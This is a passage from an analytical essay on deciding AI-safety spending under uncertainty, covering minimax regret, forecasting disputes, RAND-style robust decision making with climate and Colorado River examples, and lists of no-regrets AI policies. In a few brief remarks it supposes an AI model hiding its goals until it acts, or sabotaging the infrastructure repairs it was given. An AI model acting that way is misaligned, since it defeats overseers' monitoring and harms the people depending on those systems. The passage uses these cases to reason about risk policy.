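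This is menu dependence, and the statistician Herman Chernoff made the best-known objection to it. In a 1954 passage that Manski quotes in full, he wrote that the presence of an undesirable strategy should not influence the choice among the others. *ProblemSet1 Decisions Under Ignorance*, a University of Washington teaching sheet, illustrates the principle with a dessert menu. A diner picks chocolate cake over lemon cake and ice cream, then switches to lemon cake when the waiter returns to say there is no ice cream. Most people would find this switch odd, but minimax regret can produce the same pattern.

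The minimax-regret rule can also be manipulated. Anderson and Zachary show that any option that is the best in at least one scenario can become the rule's choice if somebody adds a suitable decoy option. In the original table, a decoy worth 900 in the ordinary-harm scenario and −1,000 in the other two would move the choice from the pause to reliability training. A company that wanted to avoid a pause would therefore have an incentive to tell its regulator about a very profitable product that a pause would delay. When a planner compares options in pairs, the rule can also produce a cycle in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x.

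Manski replies to Chernoff that a decision maker faces one actual menu and has no reason to care about consistency across imaginary ones. He observes that Chernoff reported a strong feeling about what a reasonable rule should do but never argued that minimax regret leads to worse results. Manski's reply has some merit if early release really is available, because a company that pauses in an ordinary-harm world has then forgone 150, and the larger regret reflects that opportunity cost, but the reply doesn't help when the option is a bluff.

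Another defence replaces Chernoff's principle with weaker ones. In *Games Against Nature*, Milnor (1951) began comparing such rules by their axioms, the conditions that a rule has to satisfy. According to Anderson and Zachary, the economist Jörg Stoye later found eight axioms that together lead only to minimax regret. Under one of them, a new option that is not the sole best in any scenario must not change the decision unless the planner selects it. Early release can still change the decision because its 150 beats every other option in the ordinary-harm scenario. This suggests that anyone using minimax regret should check most carefully the options that are best in one scenario but that nobody intends to choose.

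Comparing options by expected value avoids the problem, since the pause beats the research above 38% whether or not early release is on the list. Anderson and Zachary prove a more general result: if a rule combines regrets in any smooth and sensible way and also satisfies a version of Chernoff's principle, it must amount to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. A planner who wants to use regret without menu dependence must therefore accept probabilities, which are what the two sides of the AI debate disagree about most.

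### Whether anyone can put a number on the risk

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) say in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, but nothing similar to human extinction by AI has happened. The second is to calculate from a reliable model. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and can calculate from them how often large ones should occur, but AI risk depends on technology and politics, which follow no comparable law. The third is personal judgement, and forecasters' judgements differ enormously.

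In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. Among AI experts, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. Among superforecasters, people with a strong record of forecasting ordinary political questions, the median was 0.38%, and three quarters of them put the chance at 1% or less.

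A good track record doesn't show which forecaster to believe about very unlikely risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same estimates but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with one standard scoring method and about a trillion with another. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to go into AI safety or take up forecasting.

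They object to using these numbers in public policy, but accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. They argue that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A donor who funds research on a hunch of 8% risks only their own money, but a government that imposes a pause on a hunch of 40% makes everyone else bear the consequences.

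People who reason by expected value reply that every choice implies probabilities, even if nobody states them. In the two-scenario version of the example, a funder who prefers reliability training to the research acts as if the probability of loss of control were below 7.6%, and a funder who pauses acts as if it were above 38%. The classic form of this argument is Savage's 1954 proof that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms must act as though maximising expected value, measured in personal satisfaction, under some set of probabilities. If so, it is better to state the probability so that others can challenge it.

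The reply is strong but slightly overstated. Manski points out that Savage's theorem describes someone who already has consistent preferences about every possible choice, so it can't guide someone who is undecided. Some choices that look sensible also don't minimize expected cost under any probabilities. Anderson and Zachary construct a problem with three scenarios in which option x costs 4, 3 and 3, option y costs 0, 5 and 2, and option z costs 5, 0 and 0. Minimax regret selects x. But x has a lower expected cost than z only if the first scenario has a probability of at least 75%, and in that case y has a much lower expected cost than x.

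If the planner can randomize between options, there is again an implied probability. Tossing a fair coin between y and z has expected costs of 2.5, 2.5 and 1, which are lower than x's in every scenario. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, describe the general idea as a game in which nature chooses the probabilities that hurt the decision maker most. When the game has an equilibrium, the minimax-regret choice is also the best choice under those "least favorable" probabilities. In the alignment example, a funder who chose the pause with 54% probability and the research otherwise would cut the largest expected regret from 230 to 142. The least favorable probability of loss of control would be 38%.

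Lim and Park stress, however, that a probability like the 38% depends on the decision rule and the available options, and needn't represent anyone's opinion. They also show that people who choose a plan by minimax regret may want to abandon it once evidence arrives, much as a regulator might publish its conditions for approving drugs and then reject a drug that meets them. This matters to any funder who hopes to set a rule now for future spending.

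Break-even probabilities narrow this dispute considerably. In the original two-scenario example, funders who put the probability of loss of control at 10% and 35% should both prefer the research to the other options, and funders at 0.1% and 5% should both choose reliability training. Funders need to debate their estimates only if they fall on opposite sides of a threshold, and then they can focus on whether the probability is above or below it.

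The tournament estimates show how this would work, although they date from 2022 and cover extinction by 2100, which is a narrower event than loss of control. At the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, the research isn't worth its small loss in the ordinary-harm scenario. At the AI experts' median of 3%, the research beats doing nothing but not reliability training, and at 12% it beats both. Only someone with an estimate above 38% would choose the pause.

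Some of the disagreement is then about the payoffs instead of the probabilities. If the research were worth 100 instead of 490 in the loss-of-control scenario, that scenario would need a probability of 35% for the research to beat reliability training. In their Knight essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can reliably say whether some restrictions on AI would reduce or increase catastrophic risk. If a pause made matters worse even in the loss-of-control scenario, it would have no break-even probability.

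Narayanan and Kapoor conclude in their 2024 essay that governments should adopt policies that are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. A reader commented on the essay that such policies should surely also be helpful if the risk is high. Reliability training meets both conditions in the example, but in the loss-of-control scenario it is worth only 30, when an option worth 800 was available.

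### A hundred climate models

Climate economists have applied minimax regret to a real disagreement, with far better data than AI funders have. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (July 2026), Rennels, Errickson and colleagues used it to study how fast the world should cut carbon dioxide emissions when experts disagree about which economic model of climate change is right. They recombined parts of published models to create 100 possible worlds. The parts were five projections of population, growth and emissions, two climate models, two sets of assumptions about the cost of cutting emissions, and five damage functions, which convert warming into economic losses.

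For each world, the team calculated the path of emission cuts that would give the highest expected welfare if that world were real. They then tried all 100 paths in all 100 worlds. A path's regret in a given world was the gap between the welfare it produced there and the welfare from that world's best path. The team selected the path whose largest regret was smallest.

It reaches zero net emissions in 2050. About 80% of the candidate paths take longer, and 30% don't get there until after 2100. When the team instead treated all 100 worlds as equally likely and maximised average welfare, the resulting path reached zero nearly thirty years later. Peak warming under the minimax-regret path averages 2.2°C and never exceeds 2.6°C in any of the worlds, whereas across all the combinations it goes as high as 5°C. (These figures average out the uncertainty within each world.)

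Fast cuts do well because emitting too much carbon causes more regret than emitting too little. For an error of about 500 billion tonnes, the average regret is roughly four times as high and the largest regret about fifteen times as high. The result doesn't depend only on extreme cases. When Rennels and colleagues minimised average regret instead of the largest, the chosen path also reached zero in 2050, though it was slower to start removing carbon from the air afterwards. The fastest candidate reached zero in 2040, so neither method led to the most drastic path available.

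The choice of worlds still matters a great deal. The highest regrets come mainly from worlds with one damage function, in which warming slows economic growth permanently instead of reducing output for a year at a time. The same function predicts that warming would eventually make some cold countries, such as Mongolia and Finland, thousands of times richer than they would otherwise be, so the team capped the gains at 500%. Both sets of assumptions about the cost of cutting emissions come from a single earlier model, and Rennels and colleagues acknowledge that they had few alternatives. If cutting emissions quickly could cost far more than that model allows, the study understates the regret from doing too much.

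An equivalent study of AI would face this problem on both sides, because no set of published models quantifies either the damage from losing control or the cost of a pause. It would also have to account for people changing course as they learn more. In the climate study, each path is fixed until 2300, whatever people learn along the way.

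## Robust decision making and its use on AI policy

Unlike the planners in the climate study, real planners can change course when they learn something new. Robust decision making (RDM), a method developed at RAND, an American policy research organisation, lets them plan for that. Analysts test a strategy in hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, find the conditions in which it fails, and then revise it. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes the aim as making better decisions without trying to make better predictions. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, warns that seeking predictions can itself be dangerous when the problem is as complex as climate change.

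### How the method works

RAND breaks RDM into five steps, which analysts usually go through several times.

Analysts begin by framing the decision with the people who have a stake in it. Together they list the uncertainties that nobody involved controls, the policy levers available, the measures of success, and the relationships that connect them. These relationships are normally expressed as a computer model. For a city's water supply, rainfall is an uncertainty, a desalination plant is a lever, the number of years with shortages is a measure of success, and the model calculates how much water reaches the taps.

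The analysts then simulate each strategy in many futures. Each future is one combination of values for the uncertain factors, such as low rainfall, fast population growth and expensive energy. The analysts don't have to estimate how likely each future is.

Next they look for what the failures have in common, a step they call scenario discovery. They use an algorithm to find a short description of the futures in which the policy failed, whereas ordinary scenario planning begins with a few stories about the future. One common algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method, starts with all the futures and repeatedly removes a thin slice, say the wettest 5%, choosing whichever cut leaves the highest proportion of failures among the rest. It ends with a rule such as "rainfall below 90% of average and demand growth above 1% a year".

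Analysts judge such a rule by its coverage, the share of all failures that it captures, and its density, the share of the futures it picks out that are failures. Suppose a strategy fails in 200 out of 1,000 futures, and the rule picks out 180 futures, of which 150 are failures. The rule's coverage is 75% (150 of 200) and its density is 83% (150 of 180). Adding conditions to the rule usually raises the density and lowers the coverage.

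Once the decision makers know the strategies' weak points, they compare what each strategy would cost and what it would protect. The analysts lay out these trade-offs but leave the choice to the decision makers. The analysts then revise the strategies, adding hedges that help under the bad conditions or measures that make those conditions less likely, and repeat the analysis with new futures.

People who use RDM generally want a strategy that does well enough in a wide range of futures, even if it is best in none of them. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) calls this standard "robust satisficing" and looks for reasons to follow it in decision theory and voting theory.

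If a strategy fails in 20% of the simulated futures, that figure depends on which futures the analysts chose to run, so it isn't the strategy's probability of failing. *Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?* points out that analysts often sample each factor evenly and treat the factors as unrelated, which can affect which policies look robust. Analysts who use RDM can avoid stating probabilities, but they still have to choose a range for each factor.

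### The Colorado River study

The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people in the American Southwest and irrigates more than 4.5 million acres of farmland. A 1922 agreement divides 15 million acre-feet of water a year equally between the upstream and downstream states, and Mexico has a right to another 1.5 million. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre to a depth of one foot.) In 2010 the seven states and the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the river with them, began to study whether the river could keep meeting these demands until 2060.

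They combined many possible sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two sets of operating rules to get 23,508 futures. The flows came from past measurements, reconstructions of older climates, and climate models. The Bureau's planning model calculated how much water would pass through 12 reservoirs each month. One test was whether the upstream states would deliver an average of at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year over each ten-year period. Another was whether the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, would stay more than 1,000 feet above sea level.

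Under existing management, the system failed these tests in many futures. Scenario discovery traced the downstream failures to a combination of a long-term average flow below 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaging below 13 million. The river had already gone through these conditions in the historical record. The analysts could then work out what weather would produce those flows. In a climate at least 2°F warmer, the system was vulnerable even with rain and snow slightly above the historical average.

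The states and other interested parties drew up four packages of remedies such as desalination, wastewater recycling, and water saving in cities and on farms. One package contained every option, and another only those most parties could accept. In futures where the river shrank, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. A package with more environmental measures protected it less well but cost less, about $5 billion. The states went ahead with developing the options with the least regret.

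The study also found many plausible futures in which none of the packages would be enough. Bloom (2015), who extended the work, estimated that if a severe decline in the river had about a 30% probability, the basin would probably need more radical measures, such as water markets and new pricing. A funder could calculate the same kind of break-even probability for AI research, although Bloom had a detailed model of the river to work from.

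### Plans that change as evidence arrives

The four packages were adaptive plans, in which people take some measures now, watch stated indicators called signposts, and take further measures when a signpost crosses a threshold. The simulated manager of the Colorado checked three signposts every year: the level of Lake Mead, the level of Lake Powell upstream, and the river's flow over the previous five years. When they fell below the thresholds, the manager started the next project on a list of projects ranked by how much water they yielded for their cost.

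Bloom compared adaptive plans like this one with two fixed plans. Carrying on as before led to large regrets in dry futures, and building everything regardless led to large regrets in wet ones. The adaptive plans did better overall, though some still built too little for the driest futures and too much for the wettest. Thresholds that made the manager act sooner reduced the number of futures with missed targets but widened the range of possible costs.

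Bloom also sketched a possible timeline for a plan. If conditions stayed roughly the same, the basin would find 2.1 million acre-feet a year of new supply or savings by 2030. Managers would then review the evidence and, if it pointed to a severe decline, raise the target to more than 3.6 million over the following decade. Planners can also add signposts to an existing plan. In RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study*, researchers worked out what to monitor for the district's existing investments without designing rival strategies.

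Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, suggest two signposts for AI: AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume slow progress.

AI signposts can change much faster than a reservoir's water level. The Government Office for Science reports that the length of software tasks that leading models could complete with about a 50% success rate rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase. A yearly check like the one on Lake Mead could miss most of that change. AI signposts are also harder to observe than a lake's level, because AI companies hold the best evidence about how far AI is automating their research, and Sarma and colleagues expect competition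 to make the companies reluctant to share it.

*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a project proposal posted on the forum LessWrong in June 2026, argues that where everyone has a reason to keep secrets, a signpost may trigger only when it is already time to react. Funders would then have to pay for some preparations in advance, including many they will never need. If a model hid its goals, the signposts could also look reassuring until it acted.

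### What researchers have tried on AI

Nobody appears to have published a full RDM study of alignment spending, which would use a computer model to test each budget across thousands of futures and find the conditions in which it fails. Several writers have called for something like it. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), for example, ranks simulation among the most underused tools in AI governance.

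A series of forum articles gives the most detail on method. It begins with a general introduction, *Model-Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*, and turns to AI in *Rebooting AI Governance*. The second article proposes an agent-based model, in which simulated companies, governments and users follow their own rules and react to one another. An algorithm would look for combinations of policies that can't do better on one measure of success without doing worse on another, and analysts would test these in tens of thousands of futures. The article outlines two uses, fairness between demographic groups and existential risk, but the author calls the outlines "very rough and preliminary" and did not run a model.

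The June 2026 proposal is also only a proposal. Its author wants somebody to build an open-source model that think tanks could adapt, or to set up a consultancy to adapt it for them. The author had not seen anyone in AI governance use computational exploratory modelling, which simulates many possibilities without treating any of them as a forecast. The author admits that think tanks sharing a model might all make the same mistakes.

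*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) examines the safety policies that leading AI companies publish. These policies set out when a company will add safeguards or hold back a model, but they contain little about how companies and governments would work together after a failure. Mengesha recommends testing strategies against hundreds of futures, as in robust decision making, and proposes a "Scenario Response Registry" in which a public authority would maintain a library of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what they would do in each scenario and what would trigger that response, and might forfeit a bond if they failed to act. Mengesha didn't run a model either, but the registry would give modellers a written record of how the main parties intend to behave, which they currently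 lack.

Others test policies by writing scenarios. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project challenges anyone with a proposal to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. Its members tried this on their own plan for the United States and China to pause AI development before either had a superhuman AI programmer. While writing the scenario, they realised that a reliable agreement would need verification technology, much of which did not exist yet. They added a crash programme to develop it, which changed what they wanted governments to do first.

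Scenario scrutiny can also show that a policy misses the main problem. In *AI 2027*, an American company has to choose between using a system that may be misaligned and losing its lead to a Chinese rival. The AI Futures Project argues that a law making AI companies liable for harm would do little to help with that choice. The same law could still be useful in the ordinary-harm scenario, where courts have time to award damages. The group accepts that a good story is only a minimum requirement, and it thinks the biggest danger of the exercise may be fixating on one scenario. Scenario scrutiny takes little effort and can reveal flaws in a plan, but it can't show how many scenarios the plan would work in.

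The British government's method covers more futures in less depth. *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024) is a blank grid with policy options down the side and scenarios across the top, and officials mark each square "robust", "modify" or "will not work". The accompanying worksheet, *Policy Stress-testing*, sets this up as a facilitated workshop, and officials can use the five AI scenarios for 2030 as the columns. The exercise relies on narrative scenarios and the participants' judgement. It doesn't record how much a policy would gain or lose in each scenario, so officials couldn't calculate regret from the finished grid.

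Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) made this kind of grid more systematic in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They collected scenarios for four threats: loss of control, concentration of power, and the use of AI in biological and cyber attacks. Within each threat they varied three features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, to make the scenarios as different as possible. They then rated 13 of the 65 government capabilities they listed, partly on how well each would work and what harm it might do to others. This follows the principles of RDM but uses researchers' ratings instead of a simulation.

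One of their decision rules, called "no-regret", counts the scenarios in which a capability applies, gets at least the middle score for effectiveness, and avoids the worst score for side effects. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most of the rules they tried. When only decisive measures counted, however, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32%.

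Mengesha and colleagues don't put much weight on these rankings, since each is based on at most two ratings. For a funder who doubts that a catastrophe is coming, the choice of scenarios matters more, because all of them are crises. A capability could help in every scenario and still be a waste of money if no crisis occurs. Their rule is also looser than the strict no-regrets test, since they don't weigh benefits against costs.

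Economists have modelled AI safety spending, but none of these models is a full RDM study. The closest is in Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), where an AI company divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. At full speed, the company devotes 50% to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and after 18 months it has AI that outperforms top experts. A regulator tries to minimise the chance of catastrophe without depriving customers of more than 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during those 18 months, or delaying any stage of progress by more than a year.

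The regulator can cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller, by moving computing power from customers to safety research and doing more of the safety work early. Allowing cuts to capability research as well improves the result by less than one percentage point. Gan also uses minimax regret to choose a rule before anyone knows how safety research works, and finds that committing early worsens the outcome only slightly unless safety work also advances capabilities. But the model is mainly about who should give up computing power for safety, and when. Both cases assume a large danger, so they don't show whether safety research would be worth funding without one.

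### What a full study would need

It is fairly easy to list the parts of an RDM study of alignment spending.

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Policy levers | Money and computing power for each kind of alignment and oversight work; the timing of the spending; the thresholds for changing it |
| Uncertain parameters | The speed of AI progress; how often training produces unintended goals; how well models hide them; how much safety work companies would do anyway; how far that work also speeds up capabilities |
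| Measures of success | Losses from everyday errors; the cost of severe accidents; whether people keep control; the value of products that companies delay or cancel |
| Relationships | A model of how each kind of work changes each kind of harm |

The relationships between actions and outcomes are the weak part of applying robust decision making to AI policy. If a city on the Colorado uses less water, engineers can calculate how much more will stay in the reservoirs and check their model against decades of records. Nobody has a comparable way to calculate how much a million dollars of alignment research would change the chance of losing control. Researchers can measure whether a training method reduces errors in today's models, but that may reveal little about a future model that behaves well only while people are watching.

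RDM can be used even when technology is unpredictable. Molina-Perez (2016) tested seven policies for spreading clean energy technology across 3,600 futures in which the returns to research varied. The study needed a model of how emissions warm the planet, and climate scientists had already built several.

Models of AI risk have to rely on assumptions instead. In Gan's, safety knowledge scales down the hazard, meaning the chance of catastrophe in each month. If H is the total hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is:

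P = 1 − e^(−H)

Calculated backwards from Gan's results, H falls by a little under half in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 in the more dangerous one and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the other. The policy is about equally effective in both largely because, in Gan's model, a given amount of safety knowledge reduces any hazard by the same proportion. If safety research stopped working once AI systems could deceive their examiners, it would achieve much less in the more dangerous world, where people need it most.

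*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) makes an even stronger assumption, that yearly spending can guarantee a good outcome. It finds that society should be willing to pay at least 10% of its consumption every year for that guarantee, even if the risk of AI destroying humanity is only about 1%. But no available investment can guarantee safety. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) lets the effectiveness of the spending vary. In most of the cases Jones tried, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified, even without counting future generations. The exceptions mostly combined a low risk with spending that did little to reduce it.

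Whether a research programme is worth funding depends heavily on how much it reduces the risk. Suppose losing control of AI would cost 1,000, the probability is 10%, and a programme costs 10. If the programme affects no other harm, it pays for itself only if it cuts the probability by at least a tenth, from 10% to 9%. Nobody knows whether a typical programme would cut it by a fiftieth, a tenth or a half. The research could even raise the probability by helping companies build more powerful models sooner.

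An RDM study could try all of these values and report where each budget fails, which would be more honest than picking one. But effectiveness might affect the results so much more than the other variables that scenario discovery would find only that alignment research is a bad investment when it doesn't work. That would add little to Jones's exceptions. A study would be more useful if it found less obvious conditions, such as how quickly a company must respond to an alarm for monitoring to be worth its cost.

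The analysis would also need more than one model. The two camps disagree about whether organisations can contain a very capable system, and a single model would probably favour one side. Each camp could write its own, and a funder could then test the same budgets in both.

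## Published lists of no-regrets AI measures

Since April 2025, several groups have published a total of four lists of measures that they expect to be useful whichever camp is right. They chose the measures by judgement and discussion, so a funder still has to test the entries. Nobody has yet tested alignment budgets in two rival models.

### How the authors chose their measures

Narayanan and Kapoor published the earliest list in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They think regulators will struggle to identify AI's risks before people start using a system, so they favour resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. They sort resilience measures into four groups and call three of them "no regret":

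- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building the knowledge and institutions that later defences will need, through research on AI risks, transparency rules, government expertise, international cooperation and public education about AI
- direct protection, through early warning systems, defences against known AI risks, incident reporting, and legal protection for whistleblowers and researchers

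The remaining measures would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They include more competition between AI companies, partly through the open release of models, and several regulators instead of one. Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously pursue these measures too, while preparing to change course. Few policy authors say which of their own proposals would backfire if their views were wrong, and because Narayanan and Kapoor do, the rest of their list is more credible. But they sorted the measures themselves, and in April 2025 they could only hope that people with other views would agree with the result.

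Some of those people soon accepted much of it. In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a two-day workshop where members of both camps looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then drafted an essay from conversations with both sides, and Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors helped rewrite it until everyone was satisfied. The magazine Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

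The six agree that nobody has solved alignment even for current systems, and they expect tests to keep missing some problems. They want more alignment research, along with controls that would still work if alignment failed. They would strengthen protection for whistleblowers, build technical expertise in government, have independent auditors examine systems during and after training, and require developers to disclose their safety measures. They also say today's AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as data centres or nuclear weapons.

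The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, started from a request. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support the development of tools for deliberately "pacing" automated AI research. In a report that August, the institute concluded that the case for slowing down was uncertain but that some preparation was justified. It looked for measures that met five criteria:

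- They target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- They slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.
- They cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely.
- They don't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.
- They don't create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

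The institute's staff presented its final 23 recommendations to a wider audience in a guest post, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues). Only the cost criterion compares different futures, and the word "or" makes it loose. It would accept a cheap measure that achieves nothing and an expensive one whose benefits are clear but smaller than its costs, while a strict no-regrets test would reject both.

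In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, a RAND paper, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) surveyed existing AI strategies, set out six archetypal strategies that the United States could follow, and finished with several "no-regret" steps as the foundations of a comprehensive strategy. But these are strategies a government can choose, not futures it might face, so a step could fit all six and still waste money if AI progress stalls or a system escapes control. Mazarr and Agachi are also concerned with economic growth and national power in general, so the comparison below covers only the other three lists.

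### Where the lists overlap

| Measure | Narayanan and Kapoor | Asterisk essay | Institute for Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency from developers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reporting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Government expertise | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Research on alignment or AI risks | Yes | Yes | Partly, by supporting companies' alignment teams |
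| Defences against cyber and biological attacks | Yes | Partly, by helping defenders use AI | Yes |
| Independent auditing | No | Yes | Partly, through outside evaluators |
| Legal protection for outside researchers | Yes | Yes | No |
| International cooperation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Keeping AI out of control of critical systems | No | Yes | No |
| Support for a free press and fair labour markets | Yes | No | No |
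| Verification technology | No | No | Yes |
| More electricity and data centres | No | No | Yes |
| Tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment | Argue against | No | Yes |

The four measures on every list are mainly ways of finding out what AI companies and their systems are doing. Ethiopia's planners monitor coffee yields to learn what to do next, and people who disagree about the future can support these measures for the same reason. The information will protect people only if someone acts on it.

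Narayanan and Kapoor also helped write two of the three lists, so an entry that appears on all three has fewer independent supporters than it seems. The authors also don't all mean the same thing by "transparency". The Asterisk essay calls for news of the latest AI capabilities to flow quickly from companies to the public. The Institute for Progress wants companies to publish such information voluntarily and would limit legal duties to matters such as risk management, incidents and the documents that describe how a model should behave. A company could meet those duties and still keep secret much of the information the essay calls for.

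Agreement hasn't led to much action, either. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan report that they had yet to see concrete federal action on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety researchers, although both camps support all three. They blame the American policy process, in which resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can restrict AI companies by acting alone. A funder may therefore achieve more by helping to pass a measure both camps already support than by looking for another.

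### Four entries under the strict test

To count as no-regrets, an entry must be worth more than it costs in each of the ordinary-harm, severe-accident and loss-of-control scenarios. None of the lists includes this calculation, but the likely result is fairly clear for some entries.

**Early warning of new diseases.** The Institute for Progress wants the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to spend $80 million a year on genetic sequencing of samples from travellers, wastewater and hospitals. The institute acknowledges that people dispute whether AI helps novices make biological weapons, and that the measured effect was not significant as of mid-2025. The sequencing would be useful either way, because natural epidemics will still happen. If AI does make attacks easier, the same system would detect some of them sooner. It would help much less against an uncontrolled AI that did its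 damage some other way.

This entry probably passes the no-regrets test, assuming that better warning of natural epidemics is alone worth $80 million a year to a country the size of the United States. However, it is neither alignment nor oversight, so it does little to help a foundation decide how to divide an alignment budget.

**Government expertise.** The institute also wants Congress to give at least $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main body for evaluating advanced AI. An earlier institute proposal would use that sum to pay for 184 staff. To justify the spending in the ordinary-harm scenario, their improvements to the government's decisions about AI would have to be worth more than $84 million a year. That seems achievable for a government that regulates and buys AI on a large scale, but the institute offers no estimate. After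 a severe accident, officials would benefit from having staff who already knew the systems involved.

If companies were losing control of their systems, CAISI's value would depend on whether anyone with power listened to it. The institute therefore considers CAISI's autonomy, including a direct line to a senior official, more important than its size. The entry probably passes the no-regrets test if CAISI has that access, but without it, an accurate warning might have no effect.

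**AI for defenders.** Narayanan and Kapoor's no-regret measures include incentives for defenders, such as software developers, to adopt AI. The Institute for Progress proposes Operation Patchlight, a three-year national programme that would use AI to find and fix flaws in open-source software and give defenders of critical infrastructure free computing power. Both would help against ordinary hackers and would be worth more if attacks became frequent. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that even a modest advantage in resilience could compound over time in a world of "normal AI accidents", an argument that covers the two milder scenarios.

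The loss-of-control scenario is different because the defenders' own AI tools may be acting against them. A model with hidden goals, assigned to repair a power grid's software, could leave a flaw in place or add one. Narayanan and Kapoor's classification reflects this difficulty. They list incentives for defenders to adopt AI as a no-regret measure, but they put "ensuring AI is widely available for defense" among the measures that might make a superintelligence harder to control. It is hard to see how a government could do much to encourage defenders to adopt AI without also making it widely available for defense.

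As worded, the entry doesn't pass. It would come closer to passing if people or separate tools checked every repair and no model had lasting access to critical systems. These precautions would make the programme slower and more expensive, which a full calculation would have to include.

**Electricity and data centres.** The institute wants Congress to make it easier to build power plants, transmission lines and data centres. A stronger grid has many uses besides AI, so this could be worthwhile even if AI progress stalled. Households might have to pay for connections to data centres that are never built. The institute suggests covering that risk with an insurance pool paid for by the developers.

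In the loss-of-control scenario, extra computing power could speed up the research that is causing the danger. The institute includes this entry because it expects a bigger American lead over China to give companies more room for caution. New transmission lines also take about ten years on average to plan, approve and build, so lines approved now would do nothing for safety if AI took over most AI research in the next few years. The entry looks like reasonable energy policy, but it isn't a no-regrets safety measure.

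### The dispute over chip controls

The sharpest conflict is over exports to China. The Institute for Progress wants the United States and its allies to tighten their controls on AI chips and the machines that make them. In their Knight essay, Narayanan and Kapoor give export controls on hardware as an example of nonproliferation, meaning any policy that limits who can obtain powerful AI. They believe that, with limited exceptions, such policies make AI risks worse in the long run.

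According to the institute, existing controls on chip-making equipment mean that the United States and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China. But the United States can use only about ten times as much as China, because Chinese companies also use foreign-made chips. They buy some with US approval and smuggle others, and foreign factories may be making more for Chinese front companies. They also rent chips abroad. The White House has asserted that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia's top chips through a cloud service in Thailand.

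The institute puts the American lead in AI capabilities at about eight months. It estimates that closing the gaps in the controls would raise the advantage in computing power to well over a hundredfold and add several months to the lead. Stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the output of American models might add another seven months, according to an industry estimate. In the best case, the lead could exceed two years. The institute argues that American companies could then move computing power from automated research to safety, and that the government would have more leverage in negotiations.

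Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a government can keep powerful AI scarce. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and the cost keeps falling, so restrictions would have to become steadily harsher. They also worry about what would happen if the restrictions worked. If everyone relied on a few models, one flaw could expose them all, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A stolen model or a failed alignment technique would hit a society that had neglected its other defences. Only researchers at a handful of companies would have enough access to study the most advanced systems.

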